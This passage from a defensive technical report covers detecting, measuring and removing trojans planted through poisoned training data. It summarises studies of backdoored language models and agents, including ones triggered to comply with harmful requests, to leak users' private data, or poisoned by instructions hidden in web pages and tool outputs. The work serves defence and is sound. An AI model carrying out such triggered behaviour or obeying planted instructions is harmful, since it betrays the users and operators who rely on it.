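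The comparison with M0 is better at detecting an attacker who works slowly. If poisoned data add 1 to the measurement in each of nine updates, no single update looks unusual, but the total shift is 9, which is three times the standard deviation of 3 for nine normal updates. Real updates are not independent, and the poisoned shifts may not all be in the same direction, so the company would have to measure both effects on its own model.

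| Compare the new model with | Most useful for | Main weakness | Practice runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last accepted version | A trojan that enters in one update | A trojan accepted earlier is in both models | One update from a similar starting point |
| The original M0 | A trojan accepted earlier, or one built up slowly | Honest changes accumulate and can hide it | A sequence as long as the real one |
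| Both | Sudden and gradual changes | More work and more false alarms | Both kinds |

Using both comparisons is the safest choice if the company has the resources. But if each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, together they would flag up to 2% of clean updates. Over twelve updates, the chance of at least one false alarm could rise from about 11% to about 21%.

The company could also avoid a long chain by returning to M0 for every update and fine-tuning it on all the data accepted since. Each new model would then be only one update away from a model the company trusts, and MIST raised no false alarms in that situation. But the pool of data would grow with every update, so the practice updates would have to grow too. The same training run would also combine poisoned pictures from several batches. Nobody has tested whether the better comparison is worth that risk.

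### When to renew the reference

Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the reference when clean data become available after several updates, but they did not test how well this restores the original false-alarm rate. For the sign company, the clean data would be recent photographs taken or checked by its own staff.

The company should renew the reference before the scheduled date if it changes something that affects normal updates, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the batch size or the camera type. It can also keep a few clean updates out of the reference and run them through the check each time. If the check starts to flag them, the reference is out of date. A single alarm on a real update is not a reason to renew the reference, because adjusting it until a suspicious model passes removes the protection of the check.

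Data that merely passed earlier checks are also unsafe to use. In the two-label example from the section on image classifiers, an update with distances of 0.19 for "stop" and 0.15 for "speed limit" scored 21.25, well above the threshold of 13.8. If one of the 15 practice updates had used a poisoned batch and produced those distances, while the other 14 had the means and standard deviations given there, the mean for "stop" would rise from 0.10 to about 0.106 and its standard deviation from 0.02 to about 0.03. Without shrinkage, a real update with the same distances would then score only about 8 and pass.

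Renewing the reference also does not remove a trojan from the model. If M3 contains a trojan and the company makes its new practice updates from copies of M3, the reference will describe how a trojaned model normally changes. The company should therefore keep M0, every accepted version and the data behind each one, so it can return to an earlier comparison if it discovers a problem.

### How long a missed trojan lasts

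A missed trojan would matter less if later updates soon erased it. To study this, Li and colleagues, in their 2022 work on evolving models (revised in 2023), defined a trojan's γ-survivability as the largest number of updates after the poisoning stops during which the attack success rate stays above γ. If the rate is 98% when the trojan enters and 90%, 70%, 55% and 40% after the next four updates, its 0.5-survivability is three and its 0.8-survivability is one.

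They also proved that fine-tuning on clean data can undo the effect of poison under certain conditions. Suppose poisoned training has produced weights θ_mix, and clean training would have produced θ*. With a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, the theorem gives the number of steps needed to come within a distance ε of θ* as

T = α · γ_p / (ε · [α · σ_p + (1 − α) · σ_b])

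Here α is the poisoning rate, γ_p limits how sharply the loss on poisoned examples can change, and σ_p and σ_b are lower limits on the curvature of the losses on poisoned and clean examples. If both lower limits equal σ, the formula reduces to T = α · γ_p / (ε · σ), so a model trained with 10% poison needs ten times as many steps as one trained with 1%.

The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Clean training then reaches that point from any start, so the model eventually forgets the poison. The loss of a deep network, however, has many low points. Some of them may combine good clean accuracy with a working trojan, and training on clean examples would then do little to move the model away. The theorem also assumes that later data come from the same distribution as the original data, so it does not cover drift.

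Li and colleagues therefore ran experiments with real networks. They trained small image classifiers on half of CIFAR-10 or half of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used the rest for 15 updates. They rotated the digits by a further 4 degrees at each update or shifted the colours, as in their drift test. The attacker used BadNets, Blend or WaNet to poison 10% of either the original training data or the first update.

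All three trojans weakened over the clean updates, while clean accuracy stayed level. Trojans planted during the original training usually lasted longer than those planted in an update, perhaps because full training embeds them more widely in the network. Trojans with more visible triggers lasted longer than those with subtle ones, and larger changes in the data made trojans fade faster.

The effect of the poisoning rate did not match the theorem. Survivability rose with the rate at first, then fell to zero at high rates for every attack on both collections. Li and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

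Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced 0.5-survivability to zero, but after 15 updates it had also cut clean accuracy from 99% to 91% on the digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. A "slanted triangular" schedule, which raises the learning rate steadily from zero to a high peak (here 0.5) and then lowers it back to zero, avoided most of this damage. In most cases, trojans did not survive a single clean update with this schedule, and clean accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on the digits and 91% on CIFAR-10. Quadrupling the number of passes through the data had much less effect than changing the learning rate.

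Even a trojan with a survivability of zero stays active until the next update, which for the sign company could be several months away. A high learning rate may also make a new trojan easier to plant, as it did in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The company could therefore use a low rate for drivers' pictures and keep the schedule with the high peak rate for occasional training on verified pictures, although nobody has tested this combination.

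Partial fading can make a trojan harder for a defender to find by searching for its trigger. After the clean training, Neural Cleanse no longer detected any of the three trojans, and TABOR, a related search method, detected only Blend.

### Trojans that survive later training

More recent work gives much less reason to rely on trojans fading. Cui, Han and colleagues tested P-Trojan, an attack whose trigger is designed to survive later fine-tuning, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026, first released in December 2025). The attacker trains a language model and publishes it, and a user then fine-tunes it twice on clean data. In the main test, the trojan made the model refuse to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The user first trained the model on clean reviews, then on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

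Cui and colleagues measured persistence as the attack success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before it. P-Trojan's persistence was 99% to 100% in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. An ordinary trigger made of rare tokens was far less persistent. In Llama-3.2-1B, its success rate fell from 87% at release to 4% after training on clean reviews and 2% at the end.

Persistence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a trojan worked to begin with. Another attack in the comparison, which edited the weights directly, succeeded on 53% of inputs with the trigger in Qwen2.5-1.5B and on 52% after both rounds. Its persistence was therefore 98%, even though it failed almost half the time. P-Trojan started at 100%, so its high persistence does mean the attack remained reliable.

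The user replayed clean old examples to preserve the model's skills, but this also helped P-Trojan survive. When the second round included no film reviews, the attack success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. With reviews mixed in, the rates were 100% and 88%.

Boisvert and colleagues found that a trojan without such a designed trigger could also last. Their agents sent users' private information to an outside server when a harmless-looking passage appeared in a tool's output or a web page. After the agents were trained on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the customer-service tasks and 100% of the time on the web tasks. For the web tasks, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, so the training should have had a good chance of correcting the behaviour.

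Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for results, did not remove the trojan either. Boisvert and colleagues gave a trojaned agent 200 clean customer-service tasks and rewarded it for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, its completion rate on test tasks rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks did not contain the trigger, and an agent can leak data and still finish its task, so the reward did not penalise leaking.

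Another attack becomes active only after fine-tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that defined survivability) tested it on CLIP, a model that links images and text, in *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026). The attacker publishes the trojaned model, and the user fine-tunes it on clean images that the attacker has never seen. On five image datasets, the attack success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. It stayed at 94% or higher when the fine-tuning method, optimiser or learning rate changed.

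The trojaned model passed all seven detectors tested, including Neural Cleanse, because its trojan was inactive before fine-tuning. An ordinary BadNets trojan in the same experiment behaved much as it had in the older study. Its success rate fell during fine-tuning when the user's pictures came from collections the attacker had not used, from 91% to 4% on one collection and from 98% to 64% on another.

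### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies. No two of them used the same model, task and training settings, so it cannot isolate a single cause.

| Study | Model | How the trojan got in | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Small image classifiers | 10% poison in the original data or one update | Up to 15 updates | Faded, usually after one update with the high-peaked schedule |
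| Cui and colleagues, ordinary trigger | Language models, 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | The model's supplier poisoned its training data | Two rounds on different tasks | Mostly faded |
| Cui and colleagues, P-Trojan | The same language models | The supplier also designed the trigger to last | The same two rounds | 99% to 100% persistence |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Language-model agents | 25% or 50% poison in earlier fine-tuning | Thousands of examples | Attack success above 90% |
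| Li, Wang and colleagues | CLIP | The supplier designed the weights | One fine-tuning run | Attack success rose from below 1% to above 99% |

The attacker's aim explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues studied trojans that were meant to work immediately and were not designed to survive later training. P-Trojan and the dormant trojan were designed to survive it, and in experiments both outlasted ordinary trojans under the same conditions. Their attackers also controlled the training of the original model, and neither study shows that someone could achieve the same result by contributing to an update.

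The threat is more direct for a company that starts from a downloaded model, because its M0 might already contain such a trojan. If the trojan were dormant, M0 would behave normally but M1 would not. Comparing the two models might then flag the update even though all of D1 was clean.

The trojan's persistence in the agents is harder to explain, since it came from poisoned examples and was not specially designed to persist. The large share of poisoned examples may have helped it last, although Li and colleagues found that very high poisoning rates made trojans in image classifiers fade sooner. The agent that went through reinforcement learning had first been trained on a dataset with only 5% poisoned examples, or 200, which is closer to what an outside supplier could provide.

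The content and amount of the later data may also matter. An update to an image classifier trains it again on every label, and the pictures kept changing in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so a large part of the network had to adapt. By contrast, an agent's clean tasks may never involve the circumstances in which it would leak data. Souly and colleagues brought a Llama trojan's success rate close to zero with 100,000 clean examples, while the largest clean set in the customer-service test had 5,000.

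Learning rates are hard to compare across the studies because the studies used different optimisers and sometimes trained only a small part of the model. Li and colleagues showed that the learning rate can determine whether a trojan survives in a small classifier, but the dormant trojan worked at every rate tested over a hundredfold range.

The sign company can measure persistence under its own conditions by planting a sticker trojan in a copy of M0, updating the copy several times on clean data with its usual settings, and recording the attack success rate after each update. If the rate stays above 50% for three quarterly updates, a similar trojan could remain dangerous for about a year. A quick decline would be weaker evidence, because a real attacker might choose a more durable trigger.

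### Poison that returns with each update

An attacker can keep a trojan intact by poisoning enough of every update, as Li and colleagues confirmed. When they poisoned two or five updates and then stopped, the trojan generally lasted longer than after a single poisoned update, but the effect varied between attacks and collections. With the high-peaked schedule, the trojan still disappeared after the first clean update.

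Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated an attack that could be repeated at each update without the attacker sending the company any data. Developers often have a strong agent explore websites and tools, then fine-tune a smaller agent on the recorded steps. The researchers hid instructions in pages and tool outputs that the strong agent would encounter. It followed some of them, and the resulting records poisoned the smaller agent's training data. The attack success rate was 100% with 5% of the customer-service examples poisoned, and about 92% with 2.3% of the web examples poisoned. If the company collects fresh records from the same sites before each update, it can collect poisoned examples again each time.

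Filtering the records would help only partly. The best of four safety filters recognised 69% of the 1,242 poisoned web examples and flagged no clean ones, so about 380 poisoned examples would remain. In a related test, where the researchers inserted poisoned examples directly, the attack succeeded at least occasionally with 225 examples and 99% of the time with 454. For the customer-service data, the most sensitive filter caught only 21% of the poisoned examples and flagged half of the clean ones.

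## Deciding on release and responding to a flagged update

A check such as MIST can show that an update looks abnormal, but the defender still has to judge how likely a trojan is and decide what to do about the update. Both depend on facts the check does not measure, such as how common trojans are and how much harm a delay would cause.

### What a flag means

Suppose 1 update in 100 is trojaned and a check catches 90% of trojans. Out of 10,000 updates, 100 are trojaned and the check flags 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10 of the 9,900 clean updates, so a flagged update has a 90% chance of being trojaned. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, it flags 1,485 clean updates, and the chance falls to 90 in 1,575, or about 6%. The general formula is

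P(trojan | flag) = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of updates that are trojaned, d is the share of trojans the check catches and f is the false-alarm rate. MIST's threshold aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 15% is the rate measured after a second update.

The table shows the chance that a flagged update is trojaned, again with d = 90%.

| Share of updates trojaned | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 15% |
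|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 48% | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% | 40% |

Nobody knows the true share. A defender can only choose a plausible range and check whether the decision changes within it. The range would be higher for updates trained on open uploads than for updates trained on photographs taken by the defender's own staff.

If the update passes, the chance of a trojan drops from 1% to about 0.1% at either extreme of the false-alarm rate. But this assumes the check catches 90% of trojans, and MIST's detection rate comes from tests that probably used far more poison than the sign company's batch contains. If the check caught only 20% of trojans planted with 100 pictures, a pass would lower the chance from 1% to 0.8%.

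### How costs move the threshold

Let p be the chance that the update is trojaned, R the cost of releasing a trojaned update and H the cost of holding back a clean one. Holding the update is the cheaper choice when

p · R > (1 − p) · H, or p > H / (R + H)

If a wrong release does 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, the company should hold any update with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of containing a trojan. It should then hold a flagged update that has a 6% chance of containing one, even though 94% of such flags are false. If a wrong release does only ten times as much harm, the limit is about 9%, and the company should release the update despite the flag.

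For the sign company, R includes accidents and recalls, and H includes the mistakes the old model makes on snow-covered signs that the new one would read correctly. H grows as the delay continues and the old model falls further behind. A hold should therefore have a deadline for a decision, or the company will end up rejecting updates by default.

How sensitive the check should be also depends on how much harm a wrong release does compared with a delay. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the detection rate from 90% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5%. If 1 update in 100 is trojaned, the lower threshold prevents 7 wrong releases in 10,000 updates and causes about 485 extra delays. It is worth using only if a wrong release does more than about 70 times as much harm as a delay.

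### Adding a second check

Suppose the first check has a false-alarm rate of 15%, and the company adds another that catches 60% of trojans and flags 5% of clean updates. If the two make their mistakes independently, combining them gives these results:

| Rule for holding an update | Trojans caught | Clean updates flagged | Chance that a flagged update is trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags it | 90% | 15% | 6% |
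| Both checks flag it | 54% | 0.75% | 42% |
| Either check flags it | 96% | 19% | 5% |

Requiring two flags removes most false alarms but misses almost half of the trojans. If the first check flags an update and the second does not, the chance of a trojan is still about 2.5%. This is above the 2% limit, so the company should keep holding the update. The second check is therefore more useful for deciding how urgently to investigate than for cancelling the first flag.

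Two checks are independent here if, among clean updates and among trojaned ones, a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. A second run of MIST with the same practice updates is not independent of the first, since an outdated reference would cause errors in both. Different methods can also share a weakness. Human reviewers and MIST both do poorly on correctly labelled poison, for example, so a trojan that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

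A working trigger is much stronger evidence than another abnormal score. If M1 starts misreading stop signs when someone adds a yellow sticker, and M0 does not, the company no longer needs to estimate the probability that the update contains a trojan.

### Returning to the trusted model

The easiest response is to keep M0 in service, or to restore it if the company has already released M1. The company should also remove the suspect batch from the pool it uses for later updates, because otherwise the next fine-tuning run may plant the same trojan. The company should keep M1 and D1 in isolation as evidence.

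Fine-tuning M0 on the trusted subset alone takes little more effort. The result is about as trustworthy as the subset, but the classifier will not learn much about a whole winter from 100 verified photographs. The company also needs verified photographs for testing, and those used for training no longer give a fair test, so it should set some aside or verify more.

### Retraining without one source at a time

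To find the source of the abnormal change, the company can fine-tune M0 several times, leaving out a different source each time. Suppose the full update has a MIST score of 52, above the threshold of 29.6 for ten labels. If the score falls to 18 without the drivers' photographs but stays between 47 and 55 when any other source is left out, the photographs are the likely cause.

Leaving out data also makes the update smaller, which can lower the score by itself. For comparison, the company should remove the same number of pictures at random. It should also repeat each run with several random seeds, because whether a trojan installs can depend on chance.

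If two sources each contain enough poison to install the trojan, removing only one leaves the trojan in place. Fine-tuning M0 on each source alone can reveal that both are poisoned. A separate run for each of a thousand contributors would be too many, but the company can split the contributors into halves, test both, and then split the suspicious half again. Ten rounds are enough to isolate one contributor. If the attacker used many accounts, however, each half may contain too little poison to install the trojan, and both will look clean.

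Pasini and colleagues did not test this kind of search. A high score also does not prove bad intent, because the drivers' photographs may change the model most only because no others show snow. The search narrows down which pictures to inspect, and the company should look at them before it accuses anyone.

Once the company has identified the poisoned pictures, it can leave them out and fine-tune M0 on the rest. This works only if it has found nearly all of them. Goel (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found that when 1% of the training data was manipulated and the developer had identified 80% of the manipulated examples, retraining without those examples did not undo the damage. In a dataset of 50,000, that would leave 100 poisoned examples, enough for some of the trojans that Souly and colleagues planted.

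Removing a whole source is therefore safer than removing only the examples that look wrong, but it also discards clean data. A screen can avoid most of this loss if it finds nearly all the poisoned examples, as HARVEY did in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests with high poisoning rates.

### Removing a trojan from the updated model

Instead of retraining, a defender can try to repair M1. Machine unlearning methods aim to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers first developed them largely for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data from a trained model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the error on the poisoned examples, usually while training on clean ones to preserve accuracy.

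Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. No method removed every type of poison. In one test, a trojan made GPT-2, an older language model, misclassify film reviews containing a trigger word such as "Disney". The attacker had poisoned 375 of the 25,000 training reviews (1.5%), and none of the methods tested on this trojan fully removed it.

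Some of the methods did help against ordinary poisoning. An attack meant to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy reduced it to 69.6%. Further training on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. The same method usually failed against attacks on specific inputs.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, as Hillel and colleagues had suggested. The evidence for this second explanation comes from a simple linear model. If it also holds for large networks, clean data alone will do little to remove a trojan, and a repair has to use the poisoned examples or something that acts on the same part of the model.

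Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, report better results with gradient ascent on text-summarising language models. They first estimate how strongly each training example influences the model's output on 1,000 clean documents, then check the most influential examples for signs of manipulation and make the model unlearn any that show them. This restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. It still restored 78% to 82% when attackers tried to evade the defence.

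However, these attacks had no trigger and changed ordinary summaries, so their influence on clean documents was easy to measure. Examples that plant a trojan may have little influence on inputs without the trigger, so they might not rank high enough for the defender to notice. In *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, the success of unlearning also varied a good deal with the type of poisoning.

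Unlearning a backdoor works much better when the trigger is known. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes language models that learned to state their own triggers. Unlearning with these triggers reduced the success rates of five attacks to between 0% and 5.1%. With triggers found by a gradient-based search, the rates stayed between 36% and 100%.

### Using a dummy trojan for removal

The dummy-trojan method of Iwahana and colleagues requires neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples, and the defender can also apply it to a finished model. It relies on the attacker's trojan and the dummy causing similar changes in the model's internal activity.

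Iwahana and colleagues measured that similarity by averaging, for each trojan, the difference in activity between prompts with the trigger and the same prompts without it. In the middle and later layers, the averages for two trojans with the same kind of trigger and the same payload had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For different kinds of trigger, it was usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

They compared the method with five others on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a trojan that made the models comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate after each treatment of the finished model.

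| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Further training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing the smallest half of the added weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW, which makes neighbouring layers behave more consistently | 76% | 91% | 77% |
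| BEEAR, which trains the model to resist internal disturbances that cause harmful answers | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy trojan | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR's result for the random string came with a severe drop in the model's helpfulness score, from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.6, whereas the score was 5.4 after the dummy-trojan treatment. The dummy-trojan treatment also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral's scores dropped by about half a point when the defender treated a finished model.

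A dummy trojan with the wrong payload does little to weaken the real one. For example, a dummy that made the model insult the user hardly affected a trojan that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest adding several dummies with different payloads, but this takes more compute and might make the model less useful. They ran each experiment once, with 99 test prompts for the harmful-request trojans, and did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

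A company that owns M0 has less need for such repairs than someone with only a finished model, because it knows M0 is clean and can fine-tune it again with about as much compute as the original update took. A dummy trojan is more useful when the poison could be anywhere in D1, the company cannot discard the whole batch, and it has a good idea of the likely payload.

### Why a cleaned model must be tested again

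A repair can lower the attack success rate without making the trigger harmless. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this happens with gradient ascent, which lowers the logit of the attacker's label and raises every other label's logit in proportion to its current probability, without specifically favouring the correct label.

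Suppose M1 assigns a stickered stop sign probabilities of 98% for "speed limit", 1.5% for "warning" and 0.5% for "stop". The first step of gradient ascent raises the logit for "warning" three times as much as the logit for "stop". After enough steps, the classifier may label the sign "warning". The original attack success rate is then zero, but the sticker still causes a mistake.

Chapagain and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy on inputs with the trigger and compare it with that of a model retrained on clean data. One of their tests used a Llama-2 model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. After one repair method, the model classified only 6% of negative reviews with the trigger as positive, the attacker's target. But it classified just 67% of all triggered reviews correctly, compared with 79% for the retrained model.

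The paper's own method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the suspected trigger. It reached 79% in the same test, although the model still classified 20% of negative reviews as positive, so TICU would have looked worse than the other method on attack success rate alone. TICU did best in 30 of 45 settings on the paper's main measure, but some trojans remained strong. On a Mistral model that sorted news by topic, accuracy with the trigger was 47% after TICU, compared with 79% for the retrained model.

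The repair itself changes the model, so the comparison with M0 also needs new practice updates. The sign company should apply the same repair to clean updates to learn how much change the repair normally causes. It also has to recheck ordinary accuracy because, as Pasini and colleagues point out, a repaired model needs regression testing like any other new version. Finding no trigger in a search after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the trojan may still be present but too faint for the search to detect.

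### Limiting the damage before it happens

A company that expects some poisoned data can train in a way that limits the poison's effect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each part and choose the class with the most votes. Because each example is in only one part, one poisoned example can change at most one vote. The sign company could fine-tune 50 copies of M0, each on a separate set of about 200 of the 10,000 pictures, and combine their predictions in the same way.

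Suppose 40 copies classify a sign as "stop", 8 as "speed limit" and 2 as something else. In the worst case, each poisoned picture moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. Sixteen such pictures produce a tie at 24 votes each. Under the usual tie rule, as *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes it, the label with the lower number in the list wins. If that is "stop", the result withstands up to 16 added pictures, and otherwise up to 15. In general, the number is

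⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 0 if the winner also wins ties and 1 if it doesn't. The brackets mean rounding down.

The guarantee does not depend on knowing the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers trojans, provided that the trigger would not fool the classifiers if their training data had not been poisoned. The company cannot calculate the vote gap for an unknown trigger in advance, but the system can record the gap for every sign it classifies in service and treat close votes with caution.

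Withstanding 250 poisoned pictures requires a gap of at least 500 votes, so the company would need at least 500 copies even if they all agreed, or 501 if the winner loses ties. With the vote shares in the example, it would need about 780 copies, each trained on only 13 pictures. Copies trained on so little data tend to be less accurate and to disagree more, which narrows the gap again. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test results against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, where the images are harder to classify.

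Total training time need not rise much, since each copy trains on only its own part of the data. But running the classifier with 50 copies takes about 50 times the computation and storage of one, which may be too much for a computer in a car. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example to train several copies, in an arrangement that limits how many votes one example can affect.

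The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned picture can take complete control of a copy. Real attacks usually need more than one, so voting may withstand more poisoned pictures than the guarantee covers, but the company could not rely on that without tests.

The company could also assign all of a contributor's pictures to the same copy. All 100 stickered stop signs came from one driver, so they could then change only one vote. The formula would apply to the number of dishonest contributors instead of the number of poisoned pictures. An attacker could get around this by opening more accounts, so the company would need to verify contributors' identities.

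### What official guidance requires

To find a bad source or return to M0, the company needs records that it created before anything went wrong. Official guidance covers these records in more detail than it covers tests for trojans.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to check data for poisoning and tampering before fine-tuning, track where the data came from, and document any data of unknown origin. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by US security agencies with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping a signed, unalterable record of changes to the data. It also recommends cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints of the files) and digital signatures to show who approved each revision.

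*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA, advises organisations to track model versions and be able to restore a known good state after an attack. It also advises developers to test major updates as new versions, because changes to data can change how a system behaves. The sign company should therefore store each model and its data, along with the training settings, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. It should also practise restoring an old version to check that it still runs on the current cameras.

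These three documents are voluntary, while Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is binding law for high-risk AI systems once the relevant duties apply. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. It also mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not prescribe a rollback method or a maximum false-alarm rate. Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars, which the Act leaves mainly to vehicle-safety law, so the sign company would have to look there for its binding requirements.
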